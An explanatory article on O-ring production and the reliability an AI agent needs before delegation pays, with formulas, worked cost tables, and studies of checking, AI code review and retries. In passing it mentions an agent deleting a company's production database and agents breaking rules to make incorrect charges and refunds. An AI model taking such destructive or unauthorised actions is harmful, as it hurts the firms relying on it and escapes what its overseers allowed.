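# Weak-link production and how reliable AI agents must be before work is delegated to them

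## What is weak-link production?

In weak-link production, the failure of any one step destroys most or all of the value of the whole. Economists also call it O-ring production, after the rubber seals in the booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, but when NASA launched it in cold weather in January 1986, the failure of one seal was enough to make it explode with seven people aboard. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident as a model for many kinds of ordinary work.

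In a recent case from mathematics, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 problems on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction used in two dependent manuscripts. OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts the same day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), so a fault did not always lead to withdrawal.

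Weak-link production bears on how reliable AI agents must be before people delegate work to them. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It may do each step well nearly every time and still get the whole task wrong too often for anyone to delegate it. The acceptable failure rate depends partly on how the steps combine, and Kremer's model is the usual place to start.

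### Kremer's production function

Kremer wanted to explain why incomes differ so much between countries. He imagined a firm whose product requires n tasks, with one worker on each, and wrote its expected output as

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here y is output, E(y) is its average over many runs, and k is the firm's capital, such as machines and buildings. α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly output responds to capital (at α = 1/3, 10% more capital raises output by about 3%). B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone does every task perfectly, so n × B is the most the team could make with that unit.

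The part in brackets sets the model apart. Each q is a worker's skill, which Kremer defines as the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after that worker's task. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%, or one who always leaves a blemish that reduces its value by 5%. Kremer treats the two alike because he assumes that firms care only about averages. The difference matters when a ruined product causes damage beyond its own lost value, as in the 1986 Challenger disaster.

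For an AI agent, it is more natural to treat each step as either succeeding or ruining the whole task, so q here means the chance that one step succeeds. If all n steps have the same q and fail independently, the whole task succeeds with probability p = qⁿ. Kremer assumes that his workers fail independently, but whether agents do is an empirical question.

Twenty steps at 99% each give a whole task that comes out right 82% of the time. At 95% each, the figure is 36%.

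| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

In the bottom two rows, reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. That improvement would barely show in a test that scored single steps, but over a hundred steps it raises the success rate from less than half to about nine in ten.

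The number of steps in a job depends on how finely the job is divided, which the table doesn't show. In Kremer's example, a waiter's job can count as one task with a q of 0.97 or as three (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the check) with a q of about 0.99 each. The meal goes wrong equally often either way. An agent's per-step success rate therefore means little unless one knows how big a step is. Kremer uses a larger n to describe a product with more places where a mistake can spoil the whole, such as an aircraft compared with a bolt of cloth.

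### Why good workers end up together

Multiplication makes the steps complements, meaning that doing one better raises the value of doing the others well. Economists call this a positive cross derivative. In the formula, the gain from raising one q is proportional to the product of all the other q's. In a twenty-step task, for example, improving one step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of a correct result by 3.3 percentage points if the other nineteen are at 99%, by 1.5 points if they are at 95%, and by less than a tenth of a point if they are at 80%.

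Kremer uses this to derive his best-known result, that firms match good workers with good workers. Suppose a product needs two steps and the labour market has four people, two with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5. Teams of similar workers make an average of (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.06 good products per round, while mixed teams make 2 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.90. The better pairing arises without a planner, because a firm with careful people in its first n − 1 tasks has the most to lose from a careless one in the last, so it outbids other firms for a careful one.

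Pay then rises steeply with skill. If the model leaves out capital, a worker's wage is proportional to qⁿ, so in a twenty-step product a worker whose q is 99% earns about 2.3 times as much as one whose q is 95%. Kremer cites as evidence that secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks. He grants that each such fact may have several other causes, and claims only that together they make the model empirically relevant.

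Bottlenecks also lower the payoff to skill in other tasks, which gives workers there less reason to improve. If the q of every worker in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, falls by half, output falls by 75%, and so does the payoff to skill in all the other tasks.

Some work is done in stages, and workers can spot a ruined item before spending more effort on it. Kremer shows that the most reliable workers then belong at the last stages, because a mistake there destroys the most work. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands.

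All of this assumes that quantity cannot substitute for quality, so two mediocre chefs, for example, cannot do the work of one good chef.

### A softer version

Much work is less unforgiving than a shuttle launch. Kremer himself mentions "irregular" garments, which sell at half price despite slight flaws. Charles Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, keeps the idea that trouble anywhere along a chain can sharply reduce output, but makes the severity adjustable. In place of a product Jones uses a generalised average of the inputs:

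Y = (average of zᵢ^η)^(1/η)

Each zᵢ is the amount of one input, and η (eta) sets how far a weak input pulls down the result. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a firm can replace one input with another, equals 1/(1 − η), so it is below one when η is negative. Jones thinks η is plausibly negative for the inputs that firms buy from one another, because electricity, for example, is a poor replacement for transport or raw materials.

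An example with ten steps shows the effect. Nine steps are done at full strength (z = 1) and one at a tenth of that (z = 0.1).

- At η = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, and output is 0.91.
- At η = 0 it is the geometric mean, and output is 0.79.
- At η = −1, an elasticity of one half, it is the harmonic mean, and output is 0.53.
- As η falls without limit the formula approaches the minimum, and output is 0.1.

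So at an elasticity of one half, a single step done badly reduces output by nearly half. A step left undone, with z at zero, still reduces output to zero whenever η is zero or below.

Jones expected complementarity to explain a great deal about poor countries but became more cautious. Its effects were hard to quantify and often smaller than expected, because firms find ways around a weak input. A firm that adopts an unreliable machine can presumably find ways around it too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) lists supply chains during Covid-19 and the ASML machines used to make computer chips alongside Challenger as examples of weak links, and builds weak links into models of growth under AI.

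### Additive, O-ring and best-shot work

Not all work has weak links, and the value of an unreliable worker depends on whether it does. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for combining individual contributions into a common good, which may equal their sum, the smallest of them, or the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If the strength of one wall depends on everyone's combined labour, contributions add. If the enemy will climb the wall at its lowest point, only the smallest contribution counts. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, only the largest contribution counts.

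Kremer's product is similar to the smallest-contribution rule, but improving any part raises the product, while a strict minimum rises only when the lowest part improves. This difference affects where to put effort. With three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, perfecting one of the good steps raises the product from 0.41 to 0.45 but leaves the minimum at 0.5.

The table sets the cases side by side for three people who each succeed 60% of the time.

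| Kind of production | How contributions combine | Expected result, as a share of the best possible | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Their sum | 60% | Picking fruit |
| O-ring | Their product | 22% | Assembling a rocket |
| Best-shot | The best attempt alone counts | 94% | Searching for a new drug |

In additive work, a mediocre worker contributes less than a good one, and adding more workers makes up the difference. Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, calls such jobs "foolproof", meaning that two mediocre workers provide the same effective labour as one excellent worker. An agent that fails often can still be worth using in these jobs, provided that its failures do no harm beyond the lost output.

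Best-shot work reverses the matching result. Kremer gives the example of two pilots, one of whom serves as a backup. If the four workers from before are pilots, and a flight succeeds when at least one of its two pilots does the job, pairing like with like gives 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 successful flights per round, while mixing gives 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90. Each strong pilot should therefore fly with a weak one. The calculation holds only if the backup notices the failure and takes over in time, a condition that is hard to meet in much other work.

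Varian finds that when people differ in how burdensome they find effort, adding people makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable if it depends on the weakest link.

A single project can combine multiplicative and additive production. The steps within a proof multiply, since a single false one leaves the theorem unproved. The papers in OpenAI's collection mostly add, and 719 of the 722 manuscripts remained after the withdrawals. The exceptions were the two papers that depended on the faulty one. Anyone deciding how reliable a worker or an agent has to be should first ask which steps fail together.

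### Agents, delegation and reliability

Delegation means giving an agent a task to finish without a person doing or approving each step. OpenAI uses the term in roughly this sense when it estimates how many delegated research tasks its agents complete without anyone stepping in, as reported by The Rundown AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the share of its research and development work that Claude "led", meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This is a looser definition, and the two figures are not comparable.

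Reliability, in the sense that matters most for weak-link work, is how often an agent gets a task right when given it repeatedly. Capability is what the agent can do at its best. To measure the difference, researchers run an agent k times on the same task and compute two numbers, both defined in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. These are the best-shot rule and the O-ring rule again, applied to repetitions of one task. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a pass@8 of 99.9% and a pass^8 of 1.7%.

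According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the gap between an agent's results on one attempt and on many reveals solutions that the agent can produce but does not produce consistently. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured this gap on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with twenty attempts at each. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 52% of single attempts. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% on all twenty attempts.

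Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better, succeeding on 66.5% of single attempts and on all twenty attempts for 47.5% of tasks. If it had had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded twenty times in a row on only about 0.03% of them. Opus 5 must have been reliable on nearly half the tasks and failed some or all of the time on the rest. A manager who could tell these two groups apart in advance would find it much easier to decide what to delegate than one who knew only the average.

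The grading in that study also has the O-ring form, since a task passes only if every check passes. Li and colleagues write the result as a product of ones and zeros. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their tests and conclusions, with about ten checks for each workpaper. The best model passed 69% of the time on one attempt and passed all eight attempts 44% of the time. If the ten checks were independent and equally hard, a 69% pass rate would correspond to passing each check about 96% of the time. In an audit firm, a reviewer would often catch and correct a single wrong figure, and Huang and colleagues conclude that such review is still necessary.

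Reliability can also cover more than the success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering and divide it into four parts:

- consistency, or getting the same result when the agent repeats the same task;
- robustness, or holding up when instructions or tools change slightly;
- predictability, or giving warning of likely failure;
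- safety, or keeping the damage small when failure comes.

Rabanser and colleagues define all four aspects of reliability separately from capability, so a system with modest abilities can be more reliable, within its limits, than a highly capable one. An agent that fails a task every time scores as perfectly consistent on it, so consistency alone is not enough. How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

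## How reliable must an agent be before delegation pays?

An agent that gets nine tasks in ten right is reliable enough to work alone on some jobs but far too unreliable for others. The reliability required depends on how much a correct result is worth, how much harm a wrong one does, and who would otherwise do the work. The simplest case is a task whose output nobody checks, so a wrong result does its full damage. Checking and retrying can reduce the reliability required, but they take extra resources.

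### The bar for unchecked work

Let V be the value of a correct output and L the further loss that a wrong one causes. The agent costs a per task and succeeds with probability p. Delegating the task is then worth, on average,

pV − (1 − p)L − a

A human who costs w and succeeds with probability h is worth

hV − (1 − h)L − w

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the reliability bar, the lowest success rate at which delegation does at least as well as the human:

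p* = h − (w − a)/(V + L)

An agent that costs less than the human can therefore be less reliable and still be worth using, as long as the gap in reliability is no more than (w − a)/(V + L). The numerator is the money saved by delegating, and the denominator is the total loss from a wrong output, which both forgoes V and causes L.

All this assumes that the human's work is worth having. If the human would lose money on average, or nobody is available, the alternative is to leave the task undone, which is worth zero. The bar is then

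p* = (L + a)/(V + L)

An agent has to beat both alternatives, so the higher of the two bars applies.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a threshold of the same form for choosing between an agent and a chat assistant. The agent's reliability must exceed the assistant's by the agent's extra cost in time and friction, divided by the average cost of a failure. The paper concludes that very costly failures favour moving to agents sooner. This holds for an agent that costs more than the alternative and fails less, because the extra reliability is worth most where failures are expensive. For an agent that costs less than a human and fails more often, the cost difference is negative, so the conclusion reverses.

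### A worked example

Suppose a correct output is worth $1,000, the human costs $200 and succeeds 97% of the time, and the agent costs $10. The table shows the minimum success rate at which delegating to the agent pays, for four sizes of loss. It also shows the success rate this requires at each step if the steps are equally hard and fail independently.

| Loss from a wrong output (L) | Average worth of the human's work | Bar for the whole task | Per step, 20 steps | Per step, 100 steps |
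|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $770 | 78% | 98.8% | 99.75% |
| $1,000 | $740 | 87.5% | 99.3% | 99.87% |
| $20,000 | $170 | 96.1% | 99.8% | 99.96% |
| $50,000 | −$730 | 98.1% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

If a failure loses only the output itself, the agent can fail 22% of the time, against the human's 3%, and still break even with the human. When a wrong output costs $20,000, the same $190 saving offsets less than one percentage point of extra failure. A low price therefore makes up for much lower reliability only when little is at stake. Cutting the agent's price from $10 to zero would change little. The required success rate would fall from 78% to 77% in the top row and by about a twentieth of a percentage point in the third.

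In the bottom row, hiring the human loses money, so a sensible firm would leave the task undone unless an agent could do it with at least 98% reliability, which is higher than the human's 97%. Hiring the human stops being worthwhile once the loss from a failure passes about $25,700, and the reliability required of the agent rises above 97% once that loss passes $32,000.

A less reliable human lowers the bar for the agent only to a limited extent, because delegation must also beat doing nothing. If the human in the third row succeeded only 90% of the time, comparison with the human alone would put the bar at 89%. But that human would lose $1,300 per task, so the real alternative would be to do nothing, which would put the bar at 95.3%.

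The money at stake determines how reliable the agent must be on the whole task, regardless of the number of steps. The reliability required per step still rises with the number of steps, because the failure rate allowed for the whole task is divided among them. At a loss of $1,000, each step may fail about 0.7% of the time in a 20-step task, but only 0.13% of the time in a 100-step task. An agent that gets 99% of steps right meets only the top row's requirement for 20 steps, and none of the requirements for 100.

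Often a manager knows roughly how reliable the agent is and wants to know which tasks to delegate. Rearranging the formula shows that the agent beats the human as long as V + L is no more than (w − a)/(h − p). In this example, that limit is about $2,700 for a 90% reliable agent. After subtracting V, the agent can take tasks where a mistake costs up to about $1,700. A 95% reliable agent can take tasks where a mistake costs up to $8,500.

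A Princeton group that measures agent reliability rules out using an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably to automate customer service or database management. That seems too sweeping for customer service where a mistake means a second phone call, but 90% is far too low for a database that the company cannot restore.

### What goes into the loss and the alternative

L is usually the hardest number to estimate, and it depends heavily on what the agent has permission to do. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that handle a company's taxes. One retrieves financial statements and estimates last quarter's revenue, and a mistake leaves the company with a wrong number. The other also reconciles the accounts and files the returns, so the same kind of mistake can bring penalties or a lawsuit.

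Losses as large as those in the bottom row are plausible. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) works through a hypothetical lender whose system fails in 3% of credit decisions, with an average harm of $50,000 in fines, legal costs and lost reputation. Even if people stop 15% of the failures, the expected loss is $1,275 per decision. That is probably more than a clerk's time on an application would cost, so the wages saved make little difference to whether delegation pays.

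In January 2026 a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, wrote that some tasks, those that are "reliability-critical and poorly verifiable", need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. In the terms used here, these are tasks where L is large and nobody catches the mistake. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, and the researcher was warning readers not to conclude from a good score that people can delegate every shorter task.

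The note gives no derivation for the 98%, but ordinary numbers produce it. With a human who succeeds 99% of the time, a saving of $190 and a correct output worth $1,000, the bar reaches 98% when a mistake costs $18,000. With the 97% human of the example, the bar reaches 98% only when a mistake costs about $48,500, well past the point where the human stops being worth hiring. So 98% is reasonable for some kinds of work, but it would be a poor general rule, since the bar in the top row of the table is twenty percentage points lower.

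The human an agent is compared with may also have AI help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares an AI that decides alone with a person who takes its advice. The advice helps when the two have partly different information, and the AI may then have to be considerably better than the unaided person before it should decide alone. When their information mostly overlaps, people tend to mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation, and the AI should decide alone as soon as it is better than the unaided person. In the worked example, if a human with AI help succeeded 99% of the time at a cost of $150, the success rate the agent needs when a failure costs $20,000 would rise from 96.1% to 98.3%.

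An employee deciding whether to delegate a task may value the loss from failure differently from their employer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the worker's and the institution's benefits from success and losses from failure separately. An employee who would feel only $1,000 of a $20,000 loss, but otherwise values the task as the firm does, would delegate to an agent that is 87.5% reliable, while the firm would require 96.1%.

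### Averages and worst cases

Ang and colleagues argue that people who evaluate automation look at the worst outcome, not the average used in the comparisons so far. Their reason is that the benefits of automation build up gradually over many successes, while the harms can be sudden and hard to reverse, as when an agent deletes a company's production database. They conclude that "higher average reliability does not affect adoption if catastrophic outcomes remain plausible." For support, they cite prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and older research on how people use and misuse automation, but neither provides data on who adopts AI agents.

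Average results can explain some of this behaviour without any appeal to psychology. If a failure loses $20,000, raising an agent's reliability from 90% to 95% improves its average result from −$1,110 to −$60, which is still worse than the human's $170. A firm that cares only about averages would therefore also keep using the human.

The average success rate can also hide rare failures that cause large losses. Suppose most failures only waste the output, but one task in 1,000 causes a $1 million loss. That risk costs an average of $1,000 per task, as much as a correct output is worth. Raising the agent's success rate from 90% to 99% without making the disaster less likely adds $90 per task, and delegation still loses money. Making the disaster ten times rarer adds $900. Even at 90% success, delegation is then worth $790 per task, slightly more than using a human who succeeds 97% of the time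 and never causes a disaster. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes a milder version of this problem in recent models, which break rules less often overall but still make incorrect charges and refunds. It notes that infrequent severe failures can still block deployment.

Capping the loss from the disaster at $100,000 would do as much good as making the disaster ten times rarer. Ang and colleagues recommend roughly this approach. They want agents to work on isolated copies of a company's systems, with the means to undo changes, and software to block forbidden uses of data whatever the agent attempts. A cap also suits an adopter who looks only at the worst case, because it makes the worst case less severe.

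A firm that cannot survive a $1 million loss should not treat a one-in-10,000 chance of that loss as a cost of $100 per task. At 1,000 tasks a year, such a firm has a 9.5% chance of going out of business within the year. The adopter also rarely knows how often the agent really fails. Thirteen successes in a row are enough for 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 78% of the time, but showing a 98% success rate takes 149, and ruling out a disaster rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a disaster. The runs must also resemble real use. The METR researcher estimates that measuring performance at the 99% level would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task length, since a narrower set could leave out the kind of task the agent fails at.

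Adopters are too cautious when they ignore how likely the worst case is, or forget that humans have worst cases too. Driverless cars are a useful test because their average safety is unusually well documented. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles, which show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. California still barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. There were no collisions or injuries. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such services must be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers if they are to expand.

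That looks too cautious as a condition for the whole service. A car that crashes less than a human driver and costs no more is reliable enough to use, and holding it back leaves passengers with the drivers who crash more. The ban is easier to defend. It covered only freeways, and Waymo kept giving more than half a million rides a week on other roads. Similar incidents in May had led to corrections, but the cars still drove into construction zones afterward. An average over 270 million miles is weak evidence about how the cars handle a rare situation that they keep getting wrong. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of those miles were driven by an older system.

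When little is at stake, people do respond to averages, though less than they should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, one, three or five of which contained errors. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, while someone who expected the same error rate and cared only about the average payoff would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. So participants undervalued the tool most when it made the fewest errors. They may have bid low partly because they had to write their own prompts and doubted they could do it well. Participants could lose only a few cents, so the experiment cannot show how people react to a possible catastrophe.

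People seem to delegate cautiously. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and few kinds of action combined high risk with high autonomy. People might delegate this way because they compared averages and found L too large, or because they feared the worst case, and we can't tell which from these data. The 0.8% is also a share of single actions, so if irreversible actions were spread evenly, about 15% of twenty-action tasks would contain at least one.

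### Work that tolerates failure

Much work has no weak link of this kind, and some of it follows the best-shot rule. An essay on the site Experimental History cites venture capital, where a fund can afford many failed start-ups if one becomes worth a billion dollars. The essay says science works the same way and argues that strict screening does unseen harm there, because a brilliant study that never got funding leaves no trace. A firm can do the same harm if it applies a reliability bar to agents that run searches or generate ideas.

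Where a failure costs nothing beyond the attempt and no human would do the work at a profit, L is zero and the minimum success rate falls to a/V, the price of an attempt divided by the value of a success. For example, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models 68 open math problems, most of them posed by Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other models solved none. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, software that accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a failed attempt wasted money but misled nobody. At $300 an attempt and 3% success, a solution costs about $10,000, so the agent is worth using for anyone who values a solution at more than that, even though it fails 97% of the time.

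OpenAI's collection of mathematical results came from a similar search on a larger scale. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 (a little over 9%). About 63% of those were full solutions. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the cost per result was nearer $1,000 to $11,000, which is still modest for an open problem. Requiring a 98% success rate would have ruled out the project. However, only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and mistakes in the rest would waste mathematicians' time.

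Drafts and ideas can work the same way in an office. Suppose a good draft is worth $1,000, each attempt by the agent costs $10, and a bad draft wastes $50 of a reader's time. If nobody would otherwise write the draft, the bar is under 6%, and an agent that succeeds one time in ten earns $45 per attempt on average. But if the human from the worked example, who succeeds 97% of the time, would otherwise write it, the bar goes back up to 79%. The one-in-ten agent is then worth trying only if a bad draft is easy to recognise and leaves the human time to take over.

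The same occupation can contain both kinds of work. Garett Jones counts high-level law and finance among the jobs that one weak link can ruin, and routine law and banking among those that tolerate workers of mixed ability. How the output is used also matters. One reader of the Experimental History essay objected that science also has to answer many small practical questions, and cited a doctor friend who complains that the research behind some commonly prescribed drugs is weak. A bad study that other researchers can ignore still affects a patient whose doctor relies on it.

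## How far can checking, retrying and redundancy lower the bar?

When a wrong output costs $20,000, an unchecked agent that is 95% reliable loses an average of $60 per task. Adding a $40 check that catches 90% of mistakes lets the same agent earn about $808 per task. Few other changes to a job help as much, but the gain depends on how many mistakes the check catches and whether a human doing the same job would also benefit from it.

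### The algebra of a check

Take the worked example again (V = $1,000, h = 97%, w = $200 and a = $10), with a loss of L = $20,000. Add a check that costs k = $40 and catches a share d of wrong outputs. Suppose it never rejects a correct output, and a human redoes whatever it rejects, without a second check. The human's unchecked work is worth R = $170 on average.

If the agent gets the task wrong, the firm receives the human's work with probability d and otherwise bears the loss L. A wrong first output is therefore worth, on average,

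X = dR − (1 − d)L

and delegation with a check is worth

pV + (1 − p)X − a − k

Setting this equal to R gives the bar against an unchecked human:

p* = (R + a + k − X)/(V − X)

With d = 0.9, X is 153 − 2,000 = −$1,847, and the bar is 2,067/2,847, or about 73%. With d = 0.5, X is −$9,915 and the bar is about 93%. Without a check, the bar was 96.1%.

These figures flatter the agent, because only the agent's work gets the check. A firm that can check an agent's output for $40 can probably check a human's for the same price, which raises the average worth of the human's work from $170 to about $675. The fair comparison is between the two best ways of doing the job, so both should have the check. Its cost then cancels out:

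p* = h − (w − a)/(V − X)

This is the formula for unchecked work with L replaced by a smaller loss, −X. At d = 0.9, the loss from a wrong first output falls from $20,000 to $1,847, and the bar is about 90%.

| Share of wrong outputs caught (d) | Bar against an unchecked human | Bar against a human with the same check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 92.9% | 95.3% |
| 90% | 72.6% | 90.3% |
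| 99% | 24.4% | 78.6% |

The last column assumes that the check catches the agent's mistakes as often as it catches the human's. If it caught 90% of the human's but only 50% of the agent's, the agent would have to succeed 97.5% of the time, more often than the human. Such a difference could easily arise where reviewers know the usual human slips and the agent's wrong answers look plausible.

A check pays when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

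(1 − p) × d × (L + R) > k

For a 90% reliable agent and d = 0.9, the left side is about $1,815, well above the check's $40 cost. The check remains worthwhile until the agent is about 99.8% reliable. If a wrong output ruins nothing else, the human's replacement work is worth $770. Before its $40 cost, the check then saves $69 per task at 90% reliability but only $35 at 95%, so the firm should stop checking at some reliability between the two. A single check can also cover a whole chain of steps, which spreads its cost.

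### Where checking is cheap

Software tests and proof checkers make d high and k low because a computer can run them on any output without knowing the right answer. But a proof checker can't verify that the theorem is the one somebody wanted, and tests catch errors only in what their writers thought to test.

When an action is reversible, people can notice a mistake after delivery and still avoid most of the loss, so late discoveries also count toward d. If a check catches half of all mistakes and users notice and undo half of the rest with little loss, d is effectively 75%.

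Checking judgement work can take nearly as long as doing it, and two competent reviewers may still disagree. For example, a reviewer checking a consultant's report may have to trace claims to their sources, recompute figures and interpret requirements spread over several files (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *VeriHarness*).

Some kinds of check are more accurate than others, even on the same tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic graders with human verdicts on 120 tasks that agents had carried out in ordinary software. A program that read the exact state of the application matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and an AI judge that inspected the record of the agent's work matched it on 95.

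In some factory work, a short program can supply the exact answer. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models on questions about ultrasonic metal welding, such as which of eight welding cycles showed the most tool wear. The agents had to call an existing monitoring model for each cycle and combine its readings. The researchers also ran a deterministic script that applied the same rule to the same readings, and used it to grade the agents' answers and to set a minimum cost for the job.

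Three Claude models were each correct on all 18 attempts, while gpt-4.1 got 7 right (39%). In a larger set of runs with reworded questions, the average cost per task ranged from $0.02 to $0.32. Opus 4.7, one of the three Claude models, got 72 of 81 right in those runs, so its perfect score on 18 attempts was weaker evidence than it looked. All nine errors came from one task with nearly tied readings.

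A plant that always asks the same question should run the script instead of an agent. The agent is useful for plain-language requests that nobody has written a rule for, but the script can't check its answers to those. A firm can still use questions the script can answer to learn how often an agent fails and why. gpt-4.1 often loaded all eight cycles at once, read only the last, and answered with the first on the list. When Ajenifujah and colleagues made it issue one tool call at a time, its score on the six tasks rose from 25 of 60 attempts to 60 of 60. That fix cost much less than reviewing every answer.

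### How well AI reviewers catch mistakes

Where no test exists, a firm can ask another AI system to review the work. The best evidence on how well this works comes from code review. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source software, each with a bug that people later found and fixed. AI reviewers saw the change and the surrounding code but had no hint that anything was wrong. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2.97. Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. An earlier test with a different design, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), found that agents caught only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers raised.

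A check with d = 0.72 and k = $3 would put the bar in the worked example at about 94%, compared with a human whose work gets the same review. That is probably optimistic, because Opus 5 made about six comments per review, which somebody has to read, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many were wrong. If a check wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs and a human redoes them, these false alarms cost another $37 per task for a 90% reliable agent, nearly as much as the $40 check.

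Detection also depends on the code. It fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from one large company's private software. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source set, and the rest required knowledge of the wider project. Bugs were also harder to detect in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs, though that share results from how the researchers built the set. Together, humans and the best agent caught 82.1%.

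AI reviewers also miss many security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A developer who followed such a comment could spend time on the wrong repair and then believe the code was safe.

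Finding where a long run went wrong is harder still. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in agents' runs on software and computer-use tasks, then asked six AI judges to find it. At best, a judge found it in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the computer-use runs. The judges included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so current systems may do better. The judges were better at deciding whether a run had failed at all, but each one either flagged too many good runs or missed too many bad ones.

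Agents are poor at checking their own work as they go. In the same study, they never noticed their mistake in 38.5% of the runs that contained one.

### Trying again

A check also lets the agent try again, which is usually cheaper than calling in a human. If the check is perfect and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then on average the agent needs 1/p attempts for each correct output, at a cost of (a + k)/p. For an agent that succeeds half the time, that is two attempts, or $100 in the worked example.

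A human whose work gets the same check, with the same right to retry, costs (w + k)/h per correct output. The agent is cheaper as long as

p > h(a + k)/(w + k)

which comes to about 20%. The size of L has dropped out, because no wrong output gets past a perfect check.

With an imperfect check, every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong output to pass. If the agent retries until something passes, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is p/[p + (1 − p)(1 − d)], where p is the chance that an attempt is correct and d is the chance that the check catches a wrong output. At p = 0.5 and d = 0.9 that share is 91%, and at a loss of $20,000 the firm loses about $1,000 per task. At p = 0.2, with the same check, only 71% of accepted outputs are correct. Retries also don't help with tasks that the agent fails every time.

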